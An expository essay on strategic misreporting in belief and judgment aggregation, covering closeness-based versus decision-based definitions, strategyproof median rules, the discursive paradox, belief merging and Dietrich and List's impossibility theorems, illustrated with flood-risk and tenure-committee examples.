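# Manipulating another agent's beliefs: definitions by distance and definitions by decision

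## Beliefs, reports and two ways to define manipulation

Manipulating another agent's beliefs means changing them with a false or selective report to get a result that an honest report would not have produced. Formal work began mostly with groups, where several people report their opinions to a body that combines them. It now also covers a speaker persuading a single listener and AI systems talking to people. Researchers in these areas define manipulation differently.

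For example, three experts advise an agency on the chance of a flood. They believe it is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the agency averages whatever they report. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.4. If the third expert reports 1 instead of 0.6, the average rises to 0.533.

One account of why this is manipulation depends only on beliefs. The third expert thinks the right number is 0.6. Her honest report would have left the agency's belief 0.2 below that, and her false report leaves it about 0.07 below. A closeness-based account like this one defines manipulation by whether the resulting belief moves toward a target, under a measure of closeness that the modeller chooses.

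A decision-based account starts from what the agency will do with the collective probability and what people want from that decision. Suppose the agency orders an evacuation once the probability reaches 0.5. An evacuation is a loss of 1 unit for the town, and a flood that catches people at home is a loss of 2. The third expert then expects a loss of 1.2 if people stay and 1 if they leave. Her false report makes the agency evacuate, which by her own estimate reduces the town's expected loss by 0.2. By the estimate of the expert who believes 0.4, it increases the expected loss by 0.2, because the expected loss from staying was only 0.8. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the agency evacuates at both 0.4 and 0.533, so the same false report changes nothing people care about. The closeness-based verdict is the same at both thresholds, while on the decision-based account the third expert gains only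 at the higher one.

In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) drew this contrast and favoured the decision-based definition. They objected to the closeness-based approach, arguing that nobody can predict who will actually manipulate without specifying the decision and the preferences over its outcomes. One of the works they had in mind was *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* by Dietrich and List (2023). Dietrich and List left preferences out deliberately because they were asking when an agent has the opportunity to manipulate, not when she has an incentive to.

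The influencer is the agent whose report or message changes a belief. The affected agent is the person or group whose belief changes, and who may act on it. In the flood case, the third expert is the influencer and the agency is the affected agent. A decision-based account must specify whose preferences count, and the main cases in the literature differ on this. In the evacuation example, everybody wants to keep the town's costs low, and the experts disagree only about how likely a flood is. Chambers and colleagues assume shared preferences to separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about aims.

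Often the influencer has aims of her own. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time. Conflicts of interest among committee members have caused several controversies. Suppose the third expert has a similar conflict: she owns a hotel in the flood zone and wants the agency's number as low as possible. She still believes 0.6, but she reports 0, and the average drops to 0.2. With the threshold at 0.3, her lie stops the evacuation. It also moves the agency away from what she believes, so a closeness-based account that takes her belief as the target does not count it as manipulation. The modeller could make 0 the target, but would already have to know what she wants.

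The influence can also be judged by the affected agent's preferences. The test is then whether the agency does worse, by its own aims, than it would have done with honest reports, regardless of the hotel owner's profit.

None of this shows whether the influencer did anything wrong. The expert who reports 1, for example, may well be right about the flood. In voting theory, *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" purely as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences.

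### Aggregation rules and the linear pool

The formal models begin with a finite set of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. A probability function assigns each state a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the numbers assigned to the states in which it happens. The flood case has two states, flood and no flood, so a single number determines the whole function, and 0.6 can represent all of the third expert's beliefs.

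An opinion on most questions takes more than one number to describe. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a climate panel considering three yes-or-no questions: whether greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold, whether concentrations above that threshold cause ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. Of the eight combinations of answers, one is inconsistent (the threshold is exceeded, the causal law is true, and the summers are not ice-free). That leaves seven states, so each panellist's opinion is a list of seven probabilities, one for each state.

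An aggregation rule is a function that takes one probability function from each agent and returns a single collective one. The best-known is the linear pool, a weighted average:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here A is any event, Pᵢ is the report of agent i, and the weights w are fixed, non-negative and sum to 1. The agency in the flood case uses a linear pool with three weights of one third. In their survey, Dietrich and List trace the idea to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. They also report the main theorem supporting it, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. With more than two states, linear pools are the only rules that meet two conditions: the collective probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event, and an opinion that everybody shares becomes the collective opinion. If one agent has a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, the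 linear pool is a dictatorial rule, which always outputs the same agent's report.

Under a linear pool, an influencer who knows the other reports can calculate which lie would bring the pool exactly to her belief p. If the others contribute c and her own weight is w, she must report (p − c)/w. For the third expert, c is 0.2 and w is one third, so she would have to report 1.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, she reports 1, which brings the pool to 0.533. If the agency instead gave her a weight of one half and each of the others a quarter, c would be 0.15, and a report of 0.9 would bring the pool exactly to her belief of 0.6.

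### Strategyproof rules

An aggregation rule is strategyproof for a class of preferences if no agent with such preferences ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The idea comes from voting theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example of a rule that is not strategyproof. Fifteen voters rank four candidates, and each ballot gives them four, three, two and one points, from first choice to last. Candidate z beats candidate x by 52 points to 51. One voter truthfully submits the ranking y, x, z, w. If he had submitted x, y, w, z instead, x, whom he prefers to z, would have won by 52 to 51.

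Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this weakness is general, a result known as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule accepts every possible ranking, always names a single winner and has at least three possible winners, then either the rule is dictatorial or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

The theorem applies to beliefs if we treat each possible collective probability function as a candidate and suppose that every agent ranks them all. Laraki and Varloot note that only a dictatorial rule is then strategyproof, provided the agents may rank the candidates in any way. This is a strong assumption, because it allows for an expert who likes a flood probability of 0.6 best, 0.1 next and 0.59 least.

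### Medians and phantom voters

A preference over the numbers from 0 to 1 is single-peaked if it has one best point, the peak, and outcomes get no better with distance from the peak in either direction. If the third expert, in the case without the hotel, has her peak at her belief, 0.6, then she likes 0.5 at least as much as 0.4, and 0.7 at least as much as 0.8. Single-peakedness doesn't determine whether she prefers 0.5 or 0.75, since she might fear an underestimate more than an overestimate.

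Under this restriction, an agency can do better than averaging by taking the median of the three reports. If all three experts report honestly, the result is again 0.4. The table shows what the third expert can achieve under each rule when the others report 0.2 and 0.4.

| Third expert's report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.4 |

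She gains nothing by exaggerating upward, because the median does not depend on how far above the middle her report lies. She can change the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which moves it further from 0.6. Similarly, the expert who believes 0.2 can change it only by reporting more than 0.4, which moves it further from 0.2. The median already equals the middle expert's belief. The same reasoning holds whatever the others report, so no expert needs to guess whether the others are honest.

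The agency loses information by using the median. If the third expert honestly believed 0.95, the average would rise to 0.517, above the 0.5 threshold for evacuation, but the median would stay at 0.4.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules under which agents with single-peaked preferences report only their peaks. An anonymous rule, which ignores who sent which report, is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the reports together with some fixed values. The later literature calls these fixed values phantom voters. In Laraki and Varloot's version for numbers between 0 and 1, n agents come with n + 1 phantoms. If a unanimous report must always stand, the lowest phantom has to be at 0 and the highest at 1. These two cancel each other out, and the designer is free to place the remaining n − 1.

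With three experts, the flood agency has two phantoms to place. Placing one at 0 and one at 1 gives the plain median. Placing both at 1 selects the highest report, so the agency would adopt 0.6. A cautious agency can therefore follow its most worried expert without giving any expert a reason to misstate a peak, since the other two could only push the number up, further from their own peaks. With both phantoms at 0.5, the agency stays at 0.5 unless all three experts fall on the same side of it.

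Spacing the phantoms evenly, at one third and two thirds, recovers some of the benefit of averaging. If two experts report 0 and one reports 1, the plain median is 0, but the evenly spaced version gives one third, the same as the average. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way. Phantoms also work for some reports that are not single numbers. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) derives a family of phantom-voter rules for combining ranges, such as the intervals reported by a panel of experts.

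Moulin's result covers asymmetric single-peaked preferences as well as symmetric ones. An agent who cares only about the distance between the collective number and her own has a symmetric preference. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that more rules than Moulin's medians are strategyproof for such agents, including medians modified to have certain jumps. A modeller who assumes that agents care only about distance may therefore accept a rule as strategyproof when an agent with an asymmetric preference could exploit it.

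For a single number, the closeness-based and decision-based accounts can agree completely. A rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences exactly when no agent whose peak lies below the collective value can lower that value by misreporting, and no agent whose peak lies above it can raise it. Jennings and colleagues explain that if an agent whose peak lies below the collective value could lower it, some single-peaked preference with that peak would favor the new value, even if it landed well beyond her peak. If the peak is the agent's belief, this is the condition that Dietrich and List state in terms of direction alone, without preferences. The agreement extends little further, because they also prove that once the agenda goes beyond one event and its negation, only a dictatorial rule can meet their condition while preserving unanimous opinions.

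Even for one number, the agreement holds only if each agent wants the group to believe what she believes herself. The hotel owner believes 0.6, but her peak, the group belief she most wants, is 0. The median is strategyproof for her too, but only in the sense that she does best by reporting her peak. When she reports 0 instead of 0.6, the median falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and an agency with a threshold of 0.3 leaves the town where it is.

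## Manipulating a group's true-or-false judgments

Many groups have to answer several connected yes-or-no questions rather than settle on one number. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, use the example of a university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer tenure. Let p be the proposition that he teaches well and q the proposition that he does good research. The university grants tenure exactly when both are true, so the conclusion is "p and q". The committee has three members:

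| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | true | true | true |
| Member 2 | true | false | false |
| Member 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive paradox. Premise-based voting avoids it: the committee votes on p and q, infers the conclusion, and grants tenure. Under conclusion-based voting, the committee votes only on the conclusion, takes no view on p or q, and refuses tenure.

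Suppose the committee uses premise-based voting, and member 2 lies by rejecting p as well as q. Only member 1 now supports p, so the committee's view changes from (true, true, true) to (false, true, false). The lecturer doesn't get tenure, which member 2 believes is the right conclusion.

The usual measure of closeness between two sets of judgments is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which they differ. If everyone is honest, the committee differs from member 2's real judgments on q and the conclusion. If she lies, it differs from them on p and q. The distance is two both times, so the lie gains her nothing by this measure, though it gets her what she wants if she cares only about the tenure decision.

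A modeller can give the propositions different weights, as *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) does in one of its definitions. Member 2's weighted distance from the committee then falls whenever the conclusion has a higher weight than p. But to choose the weights, the modeller must decide how much member 2 cares about tenure compared with the committee's opinion of the lecturer's teaching.

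When the committee judges only one conclusion, no lie can reduce the unweighted count under premise-based voting. A lie can change the conclusion only by changing the committee's view of a premise, and a member who lies about a premise can only move the committee away from her own view of it. She therefore loses at least one agreement for the one she gains. With two conclusions, a lie can reduce the count. Suppose the committee also has to judge r, that the lecturer is a good organiser, and will make him head of teaching if p and r are both true. Member 2 rejects r and the other two accept it. If she is honest, the committee differs from her on q, r and both conclusions. If she lies and rejects p, it differs from her on p, q and r, so the distance drops from four to three.

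Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, studied how hard it is to find such lies. They proved that deciding whether a given member can reduce her Hamming distance under premise-based voting is NP-complete, though working out the result of the vote is easy. NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every large agenda. They warned against relying on this difficulty to prevent manipulation, because a problem that is hard in theory can still be manageable in practice.

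### Opportunities to manipulate

Dietrich and List define manipulability without using a distance or a preference. A rule is manipulable on a proposition if, for some combination of reports, a member disagrees with the group about that proposition and could make the group agree with her by changing her report. A rule is non-manipulable if it isn't manipulable on any proposition. Member 2's lie counts as manipulation under this definition because it makes the committee agree with her on the conclusion, even though she loses its agreement on p.

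If members can submit any complete and consistent set of judgments, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and monotonic if extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.

These properties are enough because they prevent a member from changing a verdict she disagrees with by lying. If she lies only about other propositions, independence keeps the verdict the same. If she lies about this one, she votes for the group's existing verdict, and monotonicity preserves it. Conversely, if a rule isn't independent, a member can sometimes change the group's verdict on a proposition without changing her own vote on it. One of the two verdicts must disagree with her vote. If her honest report produces that verdict, she can get her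 way by submitting the other report.

Premise-based voting isn't independent. Member 2 votes against the conclusion whether or not she lies, and nobody else changes their report, but the committee's verdict on the conclusion still changes. Conclusion-based voting is independent and monotonic, so it is non-manipulable.

Conclusion-based voting leaves the committee without an opinion on the premises. The paper's impossibility theorem shows what happens if the group insists on having an opinion on everything. In the full version of the tenure case, tenure is a proposition of its own, and so is the university's rule that links it to p and q. The theorem imposes four conditions on an aggregation rule:

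- it accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments;
- its output is always complete and consistent;
- every proposition that could be true or false is accepted for some combination of reports and rejected for another;
- it is non-manipulable.

On an agenda like this one, only dictatorial rules meet all four. The theorem covers every path-connected agenda, meaning one where each proposition leads to every other through a chain of entailments. Each step in the chain may use other propositions on the agenda as assumptions. For example, p entails tenure if we assume q and the university's rule.

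The proof first uses independence to list, for each proposition, the winning coalitions, meaning those whose support is enough to get it accepted. The chains of entailment make this list the same for every proposition. Consistency then requires that the members shared by any two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition. Applying this repeatedly shows that the members common to all winning coalitions form a winning coalition, so there must be at least one such member. No proposition can pass without this person's support, and when this person rejects a proposition, the group has to accept its negation, so this person is a dictator.

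The theorem requires the agenda to include the university's rule as a proposition that members may reject. If the agenda contained only p, q and "p and q", the committee could accept each proposition when all three members accept it, and reject it otherwise. This procedure is non-manipulable, has no dictator, and always gives complete and consistent judgments. But it gives every member a veto, and the committee in the table would reject all three propositions. Dietrich and List also point out that the impossibility disappears if the link between premises and conclusion is a subjunctive conditional, about what would follow if the premises were true.

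A group can keep non-manipulability on the full agenda by requiring a supermajority for every proposition and leaving a question open when neither side reaches it. With n members, this guarantees a consistent result if the required number of votes exceeds n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were removed. In the tenure case, that set consists of p, q, the university's rule and the denial of tenure, so z is four. A committee of twelve would therefore need ten votes to accept any proposition, and a committee of three would have to be unanimous.

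Majority voting also works if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. The tenure committee can't be lined up this way, because each member disagrees with all the others on one proposition and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Deliberation might help by getting members to see a question as a choice along a single dimension, though Dietrich and List present this only as a hypothesis from other work.

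*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves a related impossibility for a broader class of evaluation problems. It shows that no non-manipulable rule can guarantee a rational collective result if the rule must treat all individuals alike and satisfy a neutrality condition between issues. The equal-treatment assumption excludes a dictator from the start, so the proof does not derive one.

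### Incentives to manipulate

A member who has an opportunity to manipulate may not want to use it. Dietrich and List give each member a preference over the sets of judgments the group might adopt, in order to specify when she would manipulate. Strategyproofness then means, as before, that no member with the given kind of preference gains by misreporting.

Like the hotel owner in the flood zone, a member may want the group to be wrong. In the paper's example, the owner of an oil company accepts that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but the government will raise taxes on emissions if the group accepts it too. If the rule makes him dictator, the group adopts whatever he reports. The rule is non-manipulable because the group agrees with him whenever he reports honestly, but it isn't strategyproof for him because he does better by lying.

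A member's preferences match her beliefs if she wants the group to believe the truth and takes her own judgments to be true. They can also match if she has a practical aim. If all the members want the same outcome and each is convinced of her own beliefs, each will want the group to act on her own beliefs. The flood experts are in this position when they all want to keep the town's costs down.

The paper calls such members' preferences closeness-respecting. One set of group judgments is at least as close to a member's own judgments as a second set if it matches hers on every proposition where the second set does. Her preferences respect closeness if she always likes the closer set at least as much. For these preferences, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is non-manipulable. If a rule is non-manipulable, an honest report gets the member every agreement that any lie could get her, so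 the honest result is at least as close and she can't gain by lying. If a rule is manipulable on some proposition, a member who cares only about that proposition has closeness-respecting preferences and gains by lying.

This notion of closeness often leaves two results unranked. After honest reports, the tenure committee agrees with member 2 on p, and after her lie it agrees with her on the conclusion, so neither result is at least as close to her view as the other. A closeness-respecting preference can therefore favour either one, or, like a preference based on Hamming distance, be indifferent between them. Non-manipulability is demanding because it must rule out a gain under every such preference. Any rule that satisfies it also prevents gains in Hamming distance, but the reverse isn't true, since premise-based voting with a single conclusion prevents those gains and is still manipulable.

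Dietrich and List then consider two narrower kinds of preference. Outcome-oriented members care only whether the group's conclusion matches their own, while reason-oriented members care only whether the group agrees with them about the premises, perhaps because those judgments will set a precedent for later cases. Conclusion-based voting is strategyproof for both. Premise-based voting is strategyproof for reason-oriented members, because it decides each premise by ordinary majority vote, but not for outcome-oriented members. Member 2's incentive to lie about p therefore depends on whether she cares about the tenure decision or the assessment of the lecturer.

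Supporters of deliberative democracy generally prefer premise-based voting because they want collective decisions to follow from collectively agreed reasons. Another argument for premise-based voting is that, under certain independence assumptions, it is more likely than the other rule to reach the correct conclusion if each member is more likely than not to be right about each premise. Both arguments assume that members vote honestly.

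If all members are outcome-oriented, the two rules can lead to the same conclusion. Under premise-based voting, a member who rejects the conclusion never does worse by rejecting every premise, and one who accepts it never does worse by accepting every premise. If they all vote this way, members 2 and 3 reject both p and q, each premise gets one vote out of three, and the committee refuses tenure, as it would under conclusion-based voting. The committee also records that the lecturer is a poor teacher and a poor researcher, although two of the three members think well of his teaching and two think well of his research.

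The double lie also reduces the Hamming distance between the committee and each liar from two to one, since the committee now differs from member 2 only on p and from member 3 only on q. Neither could have achieved this by lying alone. The paper's definitions of manipulation cover only one liar at a time.

### Merging belief bases

The members of the tenure committee have an opinion on every proposition, but research on belief merging in computer science allows for undecided agents. Each agent has a belief base, a consistent set of logical formulas, which determines the possible worlds she accepts. A world assigns true or false to every basic proposition. A merging operator is an aggregation rule that combines the agents' bases into one, which may have to satisfy constraints such as physical laws.

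Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, studied when an agent can gain by submitting a false base. In their example, friends have agreed to avoid the mountains in bad weather. If Pierre believes the weather is bad, he has a reason to get the group to believe it. But the paper doesn't model the decision about whether to go to the mountains. It assumes that an agent's base is all we know about her, and measures her satisfaction by comparing that base with the merged one. According to the paper, one could use her full preferences directly if they were known.

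Their main example is about goals, which they treat the same way as beliefs. Marie, Alain and Pierre have to decide whether to take a long holiday, whether to go to the seaside and whether to go to the mountains. Marie accepts a short break at home, a short break in the mountains, or a long holiday with both seaside and mountains. Alain accepts a short break in the mountains or a long holiday at the seaside. Pierre accepts a short break at home or a long holiday at the seaside.

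For each possible holiday, the operator adds up the Hamming distances to the nearest option that each of the three friends accepts. The short break at home, the short break in the mountains and the long holiday at the seaside tie for the lowest total, which is one. The seaside holiday isn't on Marie's list, but it differs in only one respect from the long holiday with both seaside and mountains, which is.

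Marie now lies by leaving that long holiday off her list. The option on her list nearest to the seaside holiday is then the short break at home, which differs from it in two respects. The seaside holiday's total rises to two, and only the two short breaks remain, both of which she accepts. The table shows how four satisfaction indexes rate the result against her true list.

| Index | Definition | Honest | After the lie |
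|---|---|---|---|
| Weak drastic | 1 if she accepts at least one remaining option, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong drastic | 1 if she accepts every remaining option, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic | share of the remaining options that she accepts | 2/3 | 1 |
| Dalal | 1 − d/k, where d is the smallest Hamming distance between an option she accepts and a remaining one, and k is the number of basic propositions | 1 | 1 |

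An operator is strategyproof for an index if no agent can raise her index by lying. Marie's lie raises both her strong drastic index and her probabilistic index, so this operator is not strategyproof for either. Everaere and colleagues prove that any operator that is strategyproof for the probabilistic index is also strategyproof for the weak drastic index, and for the strong drastic index if the merged base is always consistent.

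They studied two families of operators. Model-based operators, like the one the friends used, select the worlds closest to the agents' bases. These operators can use the Hamming distance or the drastic distance, which is 0 if two worlds are identical and 1 otherwise. They can add up the agents' distances or use GMax, an egalitarian method that compares the largest distances first. Formula-based operators pool the agents' formulas and look for subsets whose formulas are consistent with each other and with the constraints. The operator C1 uses every consistent subset that can't be extended, while C4 uses only those with the most formulas. Each also has a version that treats an agent's whole base as a single formula. In the table, a base is complete if it accepts exactly one world, and "never" means that the operator fails even with two agents, a complete base for the liar and no constraints.

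| Operator | Strategyproof for the drastic indexes | Strategyproof for the probabilistic index |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance | always | always |
| Hamming distance, sum | if the liar's true base is complete, or with two agents and no constraints | if the liar's true base is complete |
| Hamming distance, GMax | weak: never; strong: only with two agents, a complete base and no constraints | never |
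| C1 | always | never |
| C1, whole bases | always | only with two agents |
| C4 | never | never |
| C4, whole bases | always | always |

The drastic distance resists manipulation well because, when the distances are summed, merging becomes approval voting. Each agent approves the worlds in her base, and the worlds with the most approvals win. Misreporting can only take approvals from worlds she accepts or add them to worlds she rejects. C4 resists manipulation badly because it counts formulas. If one agent submits a and another submits not-a, the result is a tie, which the first agent can break by submitting a in two logically equivalent forms. This doesn't work if her base is treated as a single formula.

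None of the main operators tested in the paper is strategyproof for the Dalal index, even with only two agents and complete bases. The Dalal index is higher when a winning option is closer to what the agent wants, so an agent whose own option can't win may gain by supporting one close to it. Suppose Claire wants only a short break at home, which the constraints rule out, and Denis wants a long holiday with both seaside and mountains. Under the drastic distance, if Claire is honest, Denis's option wins and her Dalal index is 0. If she claims to want a short break in the mountains, that option ties with his, and her index rises to 2/3. Her other three indexes are 0 in both cases because she accepts none of the remaining options.

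Everaere and colleagues think that giving partial credit for a close result makes more sense for goals than for beliefs. A holiday that meets most of Claire's wishes may be better than one that meets none, but a merged belief close to hers still contradicts it. This argument is reasonable if the agent wants the group to believe exactly what she does, but a nearly correct belief may be enough if she wants the group to make a good decision.

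### Overstating and understating

Marie's lie makes her sound more particular than she is. Everaere and colleagues call this erosion, where an agent reports a logically stronger base than her true one, so that it accepts fewer worlds. When the base represents beliefs, she claims to be surer than she is. The opposite is dilation, where she reports a logically weaker base, which accepts more worlds, and so claims to be less sure than she is.

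Dilation never works against a model-based operator under the weak drastic, strong drastic or probabilistic index, whichever distance is used. The worlds an agent really accepts are at distance zero from her honest base, so adding other worlds to it can only bring the worlds she rejects closer. Erosion works because it pushes rival worlds further away, as in the seaside holiday example.

When an operator sums distances, erosion is also the only kind of lie a designer has to check for under the two drastic indexes. If any lie succeeds, so does one that names a single world from the agent's true base. For example, Marie could have claimed to accept only the short break at home, and the group would have chosen exactly that.

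Marie's risk of getting caught depends on what the others know. They can expose erosion if they know that she accepts a world her report leaves out. If they know only about worlds that she rejects, her eroded report fits everything they know. They can expose dilation if they know that she rejects a world her report includes.

### Manipulating what follows from the merged base

A merged base can leave several worlds open when the group has to make a definite decision. *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs* (Haret and Wallner, 2019) studies manipulation of the step from the merged base to that decision. A proposition is a skeptical consequence of the merged base if it is true in every remaining world, and a credulous consequence if it is true in at least one.

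In one example, four agents decide which of three candidates, a, b and c, should receive an award. At least one must get it, and several can. The agents merge their beliefs by summing Hamming distances. Agent 4 believes that only a should win, but considers claiming that both a and c should.

| Agent 4's report | Remaining sets of winners | Skeptical decision | Credulous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
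| Only a (honest) | {b}, {a, b} | b | a and b |
| a and c (false) | {a, c}, {a, b, c} | a and c | a, b and c |

If the group gives the award only to skeptical consequences, a gets it because of the lie. The weak drastic, strong drastic and probabilistic indexes still stay at 0, because agent 4 accepts only the world in which a wins alone, and that world isn't among the remaining ones in either case. The Dalal index also stays the same, at 2/3.

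Haret and Wallner replace these indexes with a count of the propositions on which the group's consequences differ from the agent's own. Agent 4's lie lowers its count from two to one under the skeptical decision, but raises it from one to two under the credulous decision, because a would have won anyway and the lie adds c. Whether the lie helps therefore depends on how the group turns its belief into a decision. The count still gives every candidate equal weight. If agent 4 cared most about keeping c from winning, the lie would be a mistake even under the skeptical decision.

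The drastic distance does not prevent manipulation on this measure. Suppose two agents believe that b and c should win, two believe that a and b should, and a fifth believes that only a should. With honest reports, {b, c} and {a, b} tie, and b is the only skeptical consequence. If the fifth agent claims to support a and b, both of them win, and her count falls from two to one. Her drastic and probabilistic indexes are 0 in both cases, which is why the drastic distance counts as strategyproof for those indexes.

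Haret and Wallner also consider an agent who wants the group's result to imply a particular proposition, or not to imply it, whether or not she believes it. All the model-based operators they studied can be manipulated this way, for groups of any size, even without constraints and with complete bases. For example, if two agents say that a is true and two say that it is false, a fifth who believes it is false can make the group accept it by claiming that it is true. Like the oil company owner, she wants the group to reach a conclusion that she doesn't believe.

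Their count is strategyproof in one case. No agent can reduce her count by lying if every base is complete, there are no constraints, and the operator sums Hamming distances. This guarantee fails if any one of the three conditions doesn't hold. When all three hold, the operator amounts to a separate majority vote on each basic proposition, with both answers left open after a tie. Since no constraint connects the propositions, the majority results can't contradict each other.

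Haret and Wallner prove that an agent who targets a particular proposition never needs a complicated lie, because if any false base works, so does one that accepts a single world. Deciding whether such a base exists can still be difficult. They show that when the operator sums Hamming distances and the agent wants to remove a proposition from the skeptical consequences, this problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

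## Moving a group's probabilities toward one's own

The tenure committee's contradiction disappears if its members report probabilities and the committee averages them. If "true" becomes a probability of 1 and "false" becomes 0, the averages are 2/3 for good teaching, 2/3 for good research and 1/3 for both together. These averages are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, as averages of coherent probabilities always do.

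Dietrich and List asked whether switching to probabilities also prevents manipulation. In the tenure case it happens to. Member 2 thinks the average of 1/3 for "p and q" is too high, but she is certain that "p and q" is false and already reports 0, so she can't lower the average by exaggerating. Her reports on other propositions don't affect it. A member whose probability was 0.1 could report 0 and pull the average down. Dietrich and List's theorem shows that other ways of combining probabilities can also be manipulated.

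### What counts as manipulating a probability

The propositions form an algebra, a set that also contains the negation of each of its propositions and the "and" and "or" of any two. A proposition is contingent if it is true in some states and false in others. Let Prᵢ be what agent i really believes, Pr the collective probability function if she reports honestly, and Pr′ the collective function if she reports something else while everyone else's report stays the same. Agent i can manipulate the collective probability of a proposition p if Pr(p) differs from Prᵢ(p) and some false report gives

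Pr′(p) > Pr(p), where Prᵢ(p) > Pr(p), or

Pr′(p) < Pr(p), where Prᵢ(p) < Pr(p).

A rule is non-manipulable if no agent can do this for any proposition. If the only possible probabilities are 0 and 1, this definition is the same as the one for true-or-false judgments, because an agent can then move the group toward her judgment only by making the group adopt it.

The definition depends only on direction, so a lie still counts if it moves the group's probability past the influencer's own. Suppose the third flood expert believes 0.4, and the other two report 0.2 and 0.4. The honest average is 0.333. If she reports 1, the average rises to 0.533, which is twice as far from her belief. This is manipulation by Dietrich and List's definition, though she would have done better to report 0.6, which brings the average to exactly 0.4. Under averaging, there is always a smaller lie in the same direction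 that doesn't overshoot, but there may not be one under a rule whose output jumps.

The definition also treats each proposition separately. In the next example, the agency distinguishes minor from major floods and averages the three experts' reports.

| | No flood | Minor flood | Major flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 (each) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expert 3's belief | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average if she is honest | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
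| Expert 3's false report | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average after the lie | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Expert 3's lie moves the agency toward her belief about a major flood and away from her belief about whether there will be a flood at all. Dietrich and List count the lie as manipulation because of the first change, regardless of the second. A modeller could instead add up the differences between the agency's three probabilities and hers. This total is 0.4 both before and after the lie, and no other report would make it smaller. The other experts have already pushed the probability of a minor flood 0.2 above hers, so the agency's probabilities for the other two states must together be at least 0.2 below hers.

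This definition is based on closeness in that it takes the agent's own belief as the target and leaves out the decision, but the only structure it uses is the order of the numbers from 0 to 1. Chambers and colleagues are therefore only partly accurate when they describe the approach as one where the modeller imposes a measure of closeness from outside. We can't use the definition to judge whether one whole probability function is closer to the agent's than another, but the modeller doesn't have to decide how much an error about major floods matters compared with an error about minor ones.

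### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers aggregation rules that accept every combination of coherent reports and always return a coherent result. If the algebra contains more than just one contingent proposition and its negation, no such rule satisfies non-manipulability together with two other conditions. The first, consensus preservation, requires the group to adopt any probability function that all agents report. The second, non-dictatorship, excludes rules under which the group always adopts the same agent's probability function.

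If the agency considers only "flood" and "no flood", it has one such pair, and the theorem doesn't apply. If it considers no flood, a minor flood and a major flood, it has three pairs, since each state can be set against the other two.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. A dictatorial rule is non-manipulable and preserves consensus. A rule that ignores the reports and always returns the same probabilities is non-manipulable and has no dictator, but it does not preserve consensus, since its output stays the same even when the experts all agree on different probabilities. Averaging preserves consensus and has no dictator, but experts can manipulate the average by exaggerating their reports.

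Consensus preservation is hard to give up, and weakening it doesn't help much. Dietrich and List show that the theorem still holds if the group must respect a consensus only when all its members are certain about every proposition and agree.

### How the proof works

The proof first shows that a non-manipulable rule must satisfy propositionwise independence, meaning that the collective probability of a proposition depends only on the individual probabilities of that proposition. Suppose the other experts' reports stay fixed while expert 3 considers two reports that both give a major flood probability 0.4 but differ about minor floods. If her first report leads to a collective probability of 0.2 for a major flood, her second can't lead to a higher one. Otherwise an expert who held the first opinion could submit the second report and move the group toward 0.4. The second result is therefore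 at most 0.2, which is also below 0.4. The same reasoning with the reports swapped shows that the first result can't be higher than the second, so the two are equal.

The argument is the same if the first result is above 0.4. If the first result is exactly 0.4 and the second is not, an expert with the second opinion could submit the first report and get a result that matches her belief exactly. Changing one expert's report at a time can turn any combination of reports into any other, so independence holds in general.

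This step relies on direction. If the test were distance from 0.4, we could conclude only that the two results are equally far from it, so one might be 0.2 and the other 0.6. An expert whose probability is 0.4 would bring the group no closer to it by switching between these results, but Dietrich and List's definition counts the switch as manipulation.

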